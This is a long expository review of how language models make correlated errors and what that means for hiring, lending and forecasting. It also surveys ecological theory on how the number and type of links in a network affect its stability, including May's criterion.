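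The errors of leading models and open-weight models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. But the open-weight models were also less accurate judges, and adding a less accurate judge can make a panel worse even if its errors are independent.

Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers written by smaller ones, for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had originally made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, and it weakened to −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy.

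### Screening résumés

In a test closer to a real decision, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because any oddity in the human rating counts as an error for both models.

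They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model, they would interview the same people and reject the other 75%. When firms used different models, whether those models came from one company or several made fairly little difference to how many applicants got no interview.

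Excluding an applicant in this simulation can be correct, because the résumés came from three different fields and many applicants were a poor fit for any given job. Perfectly accurate models would all choose the same best 15 applicants and exclude the other 45.

In another simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. Firms made their best hires when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, though the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, as economic theory predicts.

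### Forecasting the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether models also make similar errors when they predict events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a yes answer to each of 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average is 0.77, which by the standard formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

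Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, because Spiro ran them in 2025 on events from as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not explain the result. The filter would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen.

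A larger problem is that even forecasters with nothing in common can have highly correlated errors by this measure, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose half of a set of events happen and two forecasters each pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, about the same as Spiro measured.

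The models were better than random, but on the 414 questions left after filtering, GPT-4o and Gemini did little better than always answering 50%. Their Brier scores (average squared error) were 0.242 and 0.248, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The filter makes the models look worse than they were, since it removes only questions they got right. Still, much of the correlation could come from events that the models found unpredictable. All three also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

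Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved toward the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But the forecasts were also moving toward the truth, and once Spiro accounted for that, the models' predictions had no statistically significant effect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. People with less experience might also rely on models more than Metaculus users do, because Metaculus users are unusually skilled. On the full set of questions, their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), about half that of the best model.

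The models' biases may instead have come from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterward the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what Spiro would expect if people had copied the models. Both correlations are based on only five topics, and the change between them was not statistically significant.

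### Similar models or hard questions?

The random forecasters show that a high correlation is remarkable only if independent systems would have a lower one. Researchers call the assumed behavior of independent systems a null model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of null model can determine whether language models appear to be a monoculture. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

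The null models of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues do not allow for some questions being harder than others. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for software, differences in difficulty are enough to make independent systems fail together. Jo and colleagues account for difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every question two numbers. One, d, is higher for easier questions, and the other, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

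Probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(1) is 0.84, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance of answering a question with d = 0 correctly, but only a 16% chance if d = −2.

Jo and colleagues then compare each answer with its predicted probability, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model gets the easier question wrong, its result is 0.84 below the prediction, compared with only 0.16 below for the harder question. Two models have excess correlation if they tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same questions, so failing the same easy question adds much more to the correlation than failing the same hard one. They also treat each answer option as a separate item that a model can correctly choose or reject, so a tempting wrong option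 counts as a difficult item.

Jo and colleagues' first experiment used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, so the models were about the same age. When they assumed that all questions were equally hard, most models appeared strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. By this standard, most of the apparent similarity came from models succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones.

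But the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the shared weakness won't show up in the results. The second experiment tested this with 57 simple programs that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them used the same method, a random forest. When Jo and colleagues analyzed the forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation. The similarity among the forests became visible as they added programs that used other methods, and then 25 artificial ones with independent errors.

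The same happened with language models. OpenAI's models on HELM appeared uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but correlated once they added other companies' models. They therefore could not determine which of two explanations is right for the first experiment's results on HELM. The models may have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them, or they may all be so alike that their shared weaknesses look like question difficulty.

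The evidence from Hugging Face was clearer. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These roughly matched the models' developers and families, rather than strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the similarity on Hugging Face is real monoculture.

No statistical method can settle the question on its own. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers without excess correlation, by treating each combination of successes and failures across models as a separate type of question. They recommend choosing null models on theoretical grounds, testing whether the result changes from one to another, and investigating why if it does.

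### Why a backup's user can ignore the null model

Allowing for difficulty changes only the explanation of a joint failure, and Knight and Leveson pointed out that the explanation doesn't matter to anyone who depends on a backup. If a company has one provider's model read contracts and another's check the results, it needs to know how often both fail together or, for a larger pool, the all-wrong rate. Neither measure requires a null model. Subtracting the failures that difficulty explains would make the backup look more reliable than it is.

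The company's best response to contracts that both models misread depends on the cause. If the contracts are ambiguous, clearer drafting would probably help more than a third provider. If both models lack the same knowledge, a model with different training might catch the mistake. The company could ask specialists to read the contracts that every model misreads, which could help distinguish the two cases. If the specialists agree on the right reading, the contracts are hard only for these models.

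### Predicting which models will fail together

Measuring joint failures directly takes many questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models' ordinary writing could reveal which ones are likely to fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model. Some models were older, such as GPT-4o mini, but others included GPT-5.6, from 2026, so this evidence is much more recent than the leaderboard data.

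Tieman and Markou compared the responses with a file-compression program, which shortens text by finding patterns in it. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when the program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x followed by y, the distance between them is:

Distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

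If two texts take up 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they have no patterns in common and take up 900 bytes together, the distance is 1.

This distance also depends on which characters the texts contain, regardless of their order. Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes of every response, measured the distances between the scrambled versions, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled distances. The remainder measures differences in how the models arrange text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, though it can't show how a model works internally.

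They then tested the models on ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one got wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate for chance, using other models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were. The correction does not account for some questions being harder than others, so questions that are hard for both models still contribute to the result.

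Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that arranged text more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation averaged −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12). Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs that arranged text most similarly and 48% lower, at 0.086, among those that differed most.

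Similarity of meaning was much less useful for predicting shared wrong answers. Tieman and Markou measured it by turning each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between differences in meaning and shared wrong answers was only −0.02. Agreement on wrong answers was almost the same for the pairs of models closest in meaning (0.141) as for those furthest apart (0.139). Two models that express different ideas in open-ended writing may therefore still make the same mistakes on questions with definite answers.

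The compression measure still only weakly predicts how similar any particular pair's errors are. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank, and it was statistically significant on just four of the ten individual benchmarks. Without the scrambling correction, distance correlated slightly in the opposite direction. Even the pairs that differed most shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes an ensemble more reliable.

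### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that companies train their models on much of the same public internet text. The models' biases resemble those of earlier human forecasters, which fits this explanation because models could have learned the biases from human writing. But Spiro did not test the effect of training data, and a resemblance across five topics is weak evidence.

Companies also tune their models in similar ways after initial training, for example by rewarding responses that people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. This is more direct evidence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning and covers only open models from 2024 or earlier.

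Architecture seems to matter less than Kim and colleagues' regression might suggest. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, but Goel and colleagues found that using a different design, Mamba, might not be enough to increase diversity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. But the errors of models from the same family were not measurably more alike than those of models from different families. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of the similarity, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%.

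Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, could copy errors directly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 HELM questions and gave different answers on only about four of them. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but the similarity makes a hidden connection seem likely. That connection could be distillation or some other shared origin.

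Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so distillation within a company can't explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes, though distillation between companies could. Another possible explanation is that better models get all the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on the same hard ones. Goel and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. That doesn't contradict Jo and colleagues' finding that difficulty accounts for much of the overall correlation, because differences in difficulty can make models fail together across a whole test even if the models are no more alike on its hardest questions.

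A controlled experiment would train models that differ in only one respect, such as their data or tuning, and compare their mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

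## When every institution makes the same wrong decision about a person

If a bank wrongly turns down an honest customer, that person can try another bank, but this helps only if the second bank doesn't make the same mistake. Systemic exclusion occurs when every institution a person applies to rejects them.

Suppose five banks use AI models to screen new customers for fraud, and each bank wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants. If the errors are independent, only 0.001% of honest applicants can't open an account at any of them, compared with 10% if the banks all use the same model. No bank could tell from its own records which situation it was in, because its error rate is 10% in both.

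Banks with different models can still end up close to the second situation if the models learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a group of qualified people so rare that the training data may not include any of them. If the data include none, the models have no evidence that such people are qualified and may all reject the same person. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people and the five banks share a sample of 1,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. If each bank collected its own sample of 1,000, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be 0.7%.

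Pooling the five samples and training one model on all 5,000 people would lower the chance just as much. In this case the harm comes more from too little data than from sharing a model. Retraining on the same sample can't add data about the missing people, but Cohen and colleagues prove that for some training methods it sharply reduces errors caused by randomness in training.

### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

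Shared errors can also hurt the institutions that make them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates privately, for instance by asking its own staff, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

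Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. Each of the two firms has a private ranking that puts the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%, and their errors are independent. The shared ranking is more accurate, with 70%, 15% and 15%.

If both firms rank privately, the firm that hires first gets the strong candidate 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires a weak one, and the second firm chooses between the strong candidate and the remaining weak one. The second firm then picks the strong candidate 70% of the time. In 60% of cases it ranks the strong candidate first, and in another 10% it ranks them second but the person it ranked first has already been hired. The strong candidate is therefore hired 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

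If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire its top two candidates, and the strong candidate is among them only 85% of the time. When the ranking wrongly puts a weak candidate first, the second firm takes the next name on the same list without a fresh assessment.

Even so, neither firm has a reason to go back to its private ranking. The table shows how often a firm hires the strong candidate:

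| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. The loss disappears if the shared ranking is good enough, which in this example means putting the strong candidate first more than 76% of the time.

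Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate private rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must on average be better than the second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately.

These conditions hold for some standard models of ranking errors but not for others. In one widely used model, the second firm does as well with a shared ranking as with an independent one of the same accuracy, so only accuracy matters. The losses are also small in most of the paper's examples. Sharing reduces the total value of the hires by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551 in one with three firms. In principle the damage can be much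 greater, because if some candidates cost more than they produce, sharing can turn an overall gain from hiring into a loss.

### When the number of places is fixed

The five banks could open an account for everyone they approved, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire everyone who seems suitable, and this changes the argument about exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on the list. Raghavan, who also co-wrote the model of two firms, now thinks the common objections to monoculture are weaker than its critics suppose.

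Sharing an algorithm may not change any one person's chances either. Hedden and Raghavan take three candidates and two firms, and assume nothing is known in advance about how the algorithms rank them. A shared algorithm can order the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate gets no job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of orderings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so the chance is one third in both cases.

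The comparison changes if the algorithms have known biases. If every available algorithm ranks some social group at the bottom, firms that share one are certain to exclude a group, while firms that use separate algorithms with different biases might not. If no algorithm is that biased, firms that share one can't exclude a whole group, but firms that use separate ones still could, because a person every firm ranks second may never get an offer.

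Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to lending and college admissions, where money and places are limited. The argument doesn't cover decisions without such a limit. Banks can suspect any number of customers of fraud, for example, so an error they share can increase the number of people excluded as well as change who is excluded.

A 2024 model by Peng and Garg, which Hedden and Raghavan describe in detail, shows what else changes when the number of jobs is fixed. Many firms compete for many applicants, and each applicant has their own ranking of the firms. Firms see only an estimate of each applicant's value, which is the true value plus a random error. Firms that share an algorithm see the same estimate, while firms with separate algorithms see independent ones. In equilibrium, all firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above the same cutoff, and applicants take the offer they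 like best.

With separate algorithms, an applicant gets a job if the highest estimate any firm gives them is above the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants if very large errors are rare enough. If large errors are common, the highest estimate mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes close to random. With a shared algorithm, adding firms doesn't improve accuracy.

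But applicants can benefit from a shared algorithm in two ways. Suppose five firms have ten jobs each. The 50 applicants with the highest shared scores get offers from all five firms, so they can all take the job they like best, and if their preferences are evenly spread, each firm fills its ten places. With separate algorithms, many successful applicants get only one offer. Kim and colleagues found the same advantage when they simulated hiring with language models. A shared algorithm also removes the extra chances that people get from sending out more applications under separate algorithms, which favor those with the time and money to apply widely.

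Peng and Garg's result in favor of separate algorithms depends on the algorithms making independent errors, which the evidence on language models makes doubtful. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm could combine all the separate estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates selected the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. The averaging algorithm would be hard to build because someone would have to collect every firm's assessments.

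Separate algorithms can also make it easier to discover a mistake. If no bank accepts a certain kind of customer, no bank will learn that those customers are honest. Hedden and Raghavan study this problem in a setting where people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has done better so far. A few unlucky results at the start can make everyone who shares the same information abandon the better option for good. Given enough time, groups that learn separately are more likely to produce evidence of which option is better. This advantage shrinks if some decision-makers also try the option that looks worse, as many online platforms do.

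### Evidence from job applications and language models

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the hypothesis that decision makers whose systems share components will tend to reject the same people. Its experiments supported it for shared training data but gave mixed results for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In 2023, Toups and colleagues reported that machine-learning systems already in use also produced homogeneous outcomes.

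*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real job applications. Pymetrics, a company that sells screening software, gave the researchers records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Pymetrics trains models to compare applicants' play with that of an employer's current staff, and each model either recommends an applicant or doesn't. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. The researchers count the rest as rejected, because employers are unlikely to consider them further.

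Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each application had an independent 42% chance of failing. Of those who applied for exactly ten, 4% got none (about 20 of only 522 people), compared with about 0.02% under independence. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than this baseline predicted.

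Few of these applicants were scored by the same model at more than one company, since only 42 models served more than one employer. But different models used the same information about each applicant. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. One bad session could therefore affect every application a person made through pymetrics for most of a year.

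The excess could also arise because some applicants are less suitable than others. Independent employers would tend to reject the same unsuitable people, just as independent programs fail on the same hard inputs. The baseline doesn't allow for this, which is the problem Jo and colleagues identified in simple null models. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that they can't say whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well.

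The hiring study compares its data with those from an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier researchers designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. With no weak applicants in the pool, employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same people. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Bana as saying that the hiring study contains no causal evidence.

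People who apply for many jobs may also do so because their earlier applications failed, which would raise the rate of total rejection among them. In a simulation that avoids this problem, Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers considered only models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

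Combining results from many employers can also hide which groups the models disadvantage. US guidelines call for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Pymetrics's models met this standard for every racial group when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions. When they examined each position separately, the models fell short for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

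Results for language models have been more reassuring. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, NeurIPS 2025) tested 50 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but people rarely faced systematic exclusion with no recourse.

That finding is compatible with the hiring data. With 50 models, at least one is likely to accept any given person, and every applicant in the pymetrics simulation passed at least one of the 495 models. Real applicants try far fewer, so how often people are rejected everywhere depends on how many institutions they can realistically approach and how similar the models are.

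### The opposite complaint: arbitrary decisions

Many models can be about equally accurate and still reach different decisions about the same person. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 90% of people can disagree about up to 20% of them, if they never make a mistake about the same person. If banks use such models, whether someone gets a loan may depend on which bank they happened to choose and not on anything about them.

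Critics of monoculture and critics of multiplicity count different things as failures. The table returns to the five banks and assumes that each one also wrongly accepts 10% of fraudsters:

| | All banks use the same model | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people whom all five banks reject | 10% | 0.001% |
| Honest people whom some banks accept and others reject | 0% | 41% |
| Fraudsters whom at least one bank accepts | 10% | 41% |
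| Average number of wrong rejections per honest person | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Independent errors greatly reduce exclusion, because almost every honest person can get an account somewhere. But they make decisions much more arbitrary, because 41% of honest people get contradictory answers. They also help fraudsters, who need only one bank to make a mistake. Making errors more independent spreads the same number of wrong rejections over more people. More accurate models would reduce both exclusion and arbitrariness. If each bank wrongly rejected 5% of honest people instead of 10%, a shared model would exclude 5% of them, and independent models would give contradictory answers to 23%.

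Using a single model doesn't guarantee consistency. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* found that changing the prompt alone made one model's predictions vary somewhat. Two banks could therefore buy the same model, word their instructions differently and reach different decisions about the same customer.

The two sides also disagree about whether a person is entitled to a chance. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people have a serious complaint if they had a claim to something but never had a real chance of getting it. Some philosophers therefore favor making such decisions partly at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates don't have equal claims, since some are better qualified, and that fairness may require hiring the best. Their reply is more convincing for correct rejections than for mistaken ones, because an honest person whom a shared model misclassifies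 as a fraudster has as strong a claim to an account as the honest people it accepts.

Independent errors protect that person only if the banks also act independently. If the banks shared their fraud suspicions and each refused anyone another had flagged, one bank's mistake would shut a person out everywhere. With five different models, 41% of honest people who applied to all five banks would be refused an account everywhere, compared with 10% if all five used the same model.

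## Ecological theory: when more species and more links destabilize

When banks share their fraud suspicions, a sixth bank adds another opinion about each customer, but also new links through which a mistake can spread. Ecologists have debated since the 1950s whether a network becomes more or less stable as it gains members and links. Their work concerned animals and plants, but much of their mathematics applies to any set of interacting parts.

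### How ecologists changed their minds

Until about 1970, most ecologists thought that more complex communities were more stable. Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, dates the idea that "complexity begets stability" to at least 1880.

Charles Elton argued in the 1950s that more diverse ecosystems are more stable, relying on field observations that McCann (2000) summarizes in a history of the debate. Foreign species most often invade farmland, where people have left few other species. Plant-eating insects have sudden outbreaks in northern forests but not in the much more diverse tropical ones. Elton concluded that a large number of predators and parasites keeps any one population from exploding. The forest comparison is suggestive at best, since northern and tropical forests also differ in climate.

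MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, proposed a mechanism. He called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others. When a species becomes too common, many predators can share the surplus. When it becomes scarce, predators that have other prey can eat those instead. MacArthur therefore measured stability by how many routes energy can take from the bottom of the food web to the top. If p is the share of energy that takes a given route, then:

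Stability = −Σ p log p

A web with one route scores 0, and a web with four equally used routes scores 1.39. MacArthur thought this could explain why Arctic populations vary so much, because a community with few species can't have many routes.

A company that keeps accounts with several AI providers reasons in much the same way. But MacArthur assumed on intuition, rather than proved, that a community's stability should rise with its number of links, and he chose a formula that met this requirement. The formula also leaves out how strongly species affect each other and whether an effect can travel around a loop back to the species that started it.

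Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, working under the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby, used a computer to generate random systems of two to ten parts. Each part would settle down if left alone, and Gardner varied how many of the possible links between parts were missing. For a 75% chance of stability, about 37% of the links had to be missing in a system of three parts, and 83% in a system of ten. The change from unstable to stable was also abrupt. Systems of ten parts were almost certainly unstable when fewer than about 85% of the links were missing, and almost certainly stable when more were.

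Gardner pointed out that a system without loops is always stable if each part is stable on its own. One part depends on nothing else, so it settles first. The parts that depend only on it settle next, and so on. Adding links makes loops more likely, and a loop can feed a disturbance back to its source.

Gardner and Ashby published simulations of this kind in 1970. Two years later, Robert May showed mathematically that large systems have the same sharp threshold and worked out where it lies. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, describes May's model as a counterexample to the old intuition. The model showed that complexity alone doesn't make a system stable, though it did not prove that real ecosystems are fragile.

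### May's criterion

May considered how a community at equilibrium, where every population holds steady, responds to a small disturbance. The community is locally stable if every sufficiently small disturbance dies out.

Close to equilibrium, the effect of one species on another is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, so a single table of numbers can describe all the effects. Ecologists call this table the community matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the effect that a small rise in species j has on the growth of species i. May filled the matrix at random, and four quantities describe the result, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) sets out:

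- S is the number of species.
- C, the connectance, is the chance that one species directly affects another.
- σ, the interaction strength, is the standard deviation of the effects that exist. Their average is zero, so helpful and harmful effects balance out.
- d, the self-regulation, is the rate at which a species would return to its equilibrium level if all the others stayed at theirs.

Suppose that a disturbance has moved every population by about the same amount, x, some up and some down. Roughly SC other species affect any given species, and each pushes it up or down by about σx. If all the pushes had the same direction, they would add up to SCσx. But their directions are random, so they partly cancel. The variances of independent pushes add, which gives the total a variance of SCσ²x² and a typical size of σ√(SC)x. Self-regulation pulls the species back by dx. The pull is stronger than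 the push, and the disturbance dies out, if:

σ√(SC) < d

This is only a sketch, because the links could happen to reinforce some patterns of disturbance. The full argument covers every pattern by treating any disturbance as a combination of S basic patterns, each with its own growth rate, called an eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is a complex number whose real part gives the speed of growth or decay and whose imaginary part gives the speed of oscillation. For a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a disk centered at −d with radius σ√(SC). If the radius is less than d, every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so every pattern decays.

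With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, the left side of the criterion is 0.5 for 10 species, 1 for 40 and 1.5 for 90. The limit is 40 species, each directly affected by about four others. A web could have 160 species before reaching the limit if the effects were half as strong, if three quarters of the links were removed, or if self-regulation doubled.

### Why the signs of the links matter

In May's matrix, the effect of foxes on rabbits is independent of the effect of rabbits on foxes. In nature the two effects are usually related. Foxes harm rabbits and rabbits help foxes, so the effects have opposite signs. The signs are the same when two competitors harm each other or when mutualists, such as bees and flowers, help each other.

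If two species each have self-regulation d and affect each other by a and b, a disturbance to their populations has two growth rates, −d + √(ab) and −d − √(ab). When d is 1 and a and b are both 0.5, the slower-fading pattern decays at a rate of 0.5, compared with 1 if the species did not interact. It fades more slowly because the species reinforce each other's changes, as when more bees lead to more flowers, which lead to more bees. If a and b are both 1.2, the disturbance grows. Competitors behave the same way, because a rise in one species suppresses the other, which helps the first rise further.

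When a and b have opposite signs, ab is negative and its square root is imaginary. The link then makes the populations oscillate but does not make the disturbance grow, because extra rabbits feed extra foxes, which eat the extra rabbits. The disturbance fades at a rate of 1, as it would without the link.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, extended this to large webs. In an earlier version of the paper, Allesina and Tang (2011) describe the pairing with one number, τ, which is the average product of the two effects in a pair divided by σ². May's disk becomes an ellipse, and the criterion becomes:

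σ√(SC)(1 + τ) < d

τ is zero for random links. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, τ is −0.64 for predators and prey, so the ellipse is 36% as wide as May's disk. The ellipse's width depends on the square root of S, so this narrowing raises the limit from 40 species to 302. In a mixture of mutualists and competitors, τ is +0.64 and the limit drops to 14.

A web with only mutualists needs a different formula, because the effects no longer average zero. If every population rises slightly, each species gets a push in the same direction from all its partners. These pushes add up without canceling, so their total grows in proportion to S instead of √S. The average strength of a link is σ√(2/π), and the criterion is:

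(S − 1)Cσ√(2/π) < d

With the same numbers as before, that allows 26 species. (Allesina and Tang list the result as 15, which doesn't match the formula they print.) They also generated 1,000 random webs of each size and recorded the largest size at which at least half were stable:

| Links between species | Limit from the formula | Limit in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 302 | 314 |
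| Random | 40 | 50 |
| Competition | 15 | 17 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 14 | 17 |
| Mutualism | 26 | 16 |

The formulas are for large webs, which is probably why the mutualism formula is inaccurate here. In a web of 26 species with a connectance of 0.1, a typical species has only two or three partners, and a few well-connected species can make the web unstable even if the average species has too few links to do so.

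Mutualism becomes more destabilizing relative to random links as webs grow. If every link were a tenth as strong, the limit for random links would rise a hundredfold, to 4,000 species, but the limit for mutualism would rise only about tenfold, to 251.

### Objections to May's argument

The oldest objection is that real food webs are not random. According to McCann, the ecologist Peter Yodzis built models in 1981 from recorded feeding relationships and plausible interaction strengths, and they were generally more stable than random webs. Allesina and Tang found that the pattern of who eats whom doesn't explain this stability on its own. When they arranged predator–prey links according to two standard models of food webs, the stability limit in simulations fell from 314 species to 298 with one model and 149 with the other. They suggest that real webs may be stable because the pattern of links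 is related to their strength. For example, a predator that eats many kinds of prey may have only a weak effect on each.

Dividing a network into groups can also make it more stable. May used Gardner and Ashby's simulations to compare communities of 12 species with roughly the same number of links. Almost none were stable when the links were spread across the whole community, but 35% were when the links fell within three separate groups of four species. This kind of grouping is called modularity, though real modules usually have some links between them. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) reviews later work that found a smaller benefit, which depended on the groups being similar in size and the average effect between species being negative.

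In most cases, such findings have moved May's limit but not removed it. Sidhom and Galla (2024), in *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities*, conclude from the literature that realistic features change the quantitative results but too much complexity still causes instability. Predator–prey webs may be an exception. Allesina and Tang show that these can be stable at any size if predators and prey are tightly coupled, which in their model means that few links are weak. If link strengths follow a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, with the same σ but fewer weak links, the limit for these webs rises from 302 species to about 640.

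Another objection is that May assumed an equilibrium with every species present and never asked whether one existed. The equations might balance only if some population were negative. Sidhom and Galla avoid this by simulating how populations change over time and studying the stability of the community that remains after some species die out. Large variation in interaction strength can still destabilize this community, and predator–prey relationships still help stabilize it. But when three or more species interact at once, more competition can make the community more stable, which doesn't happen in the model where species interact only in pairs.

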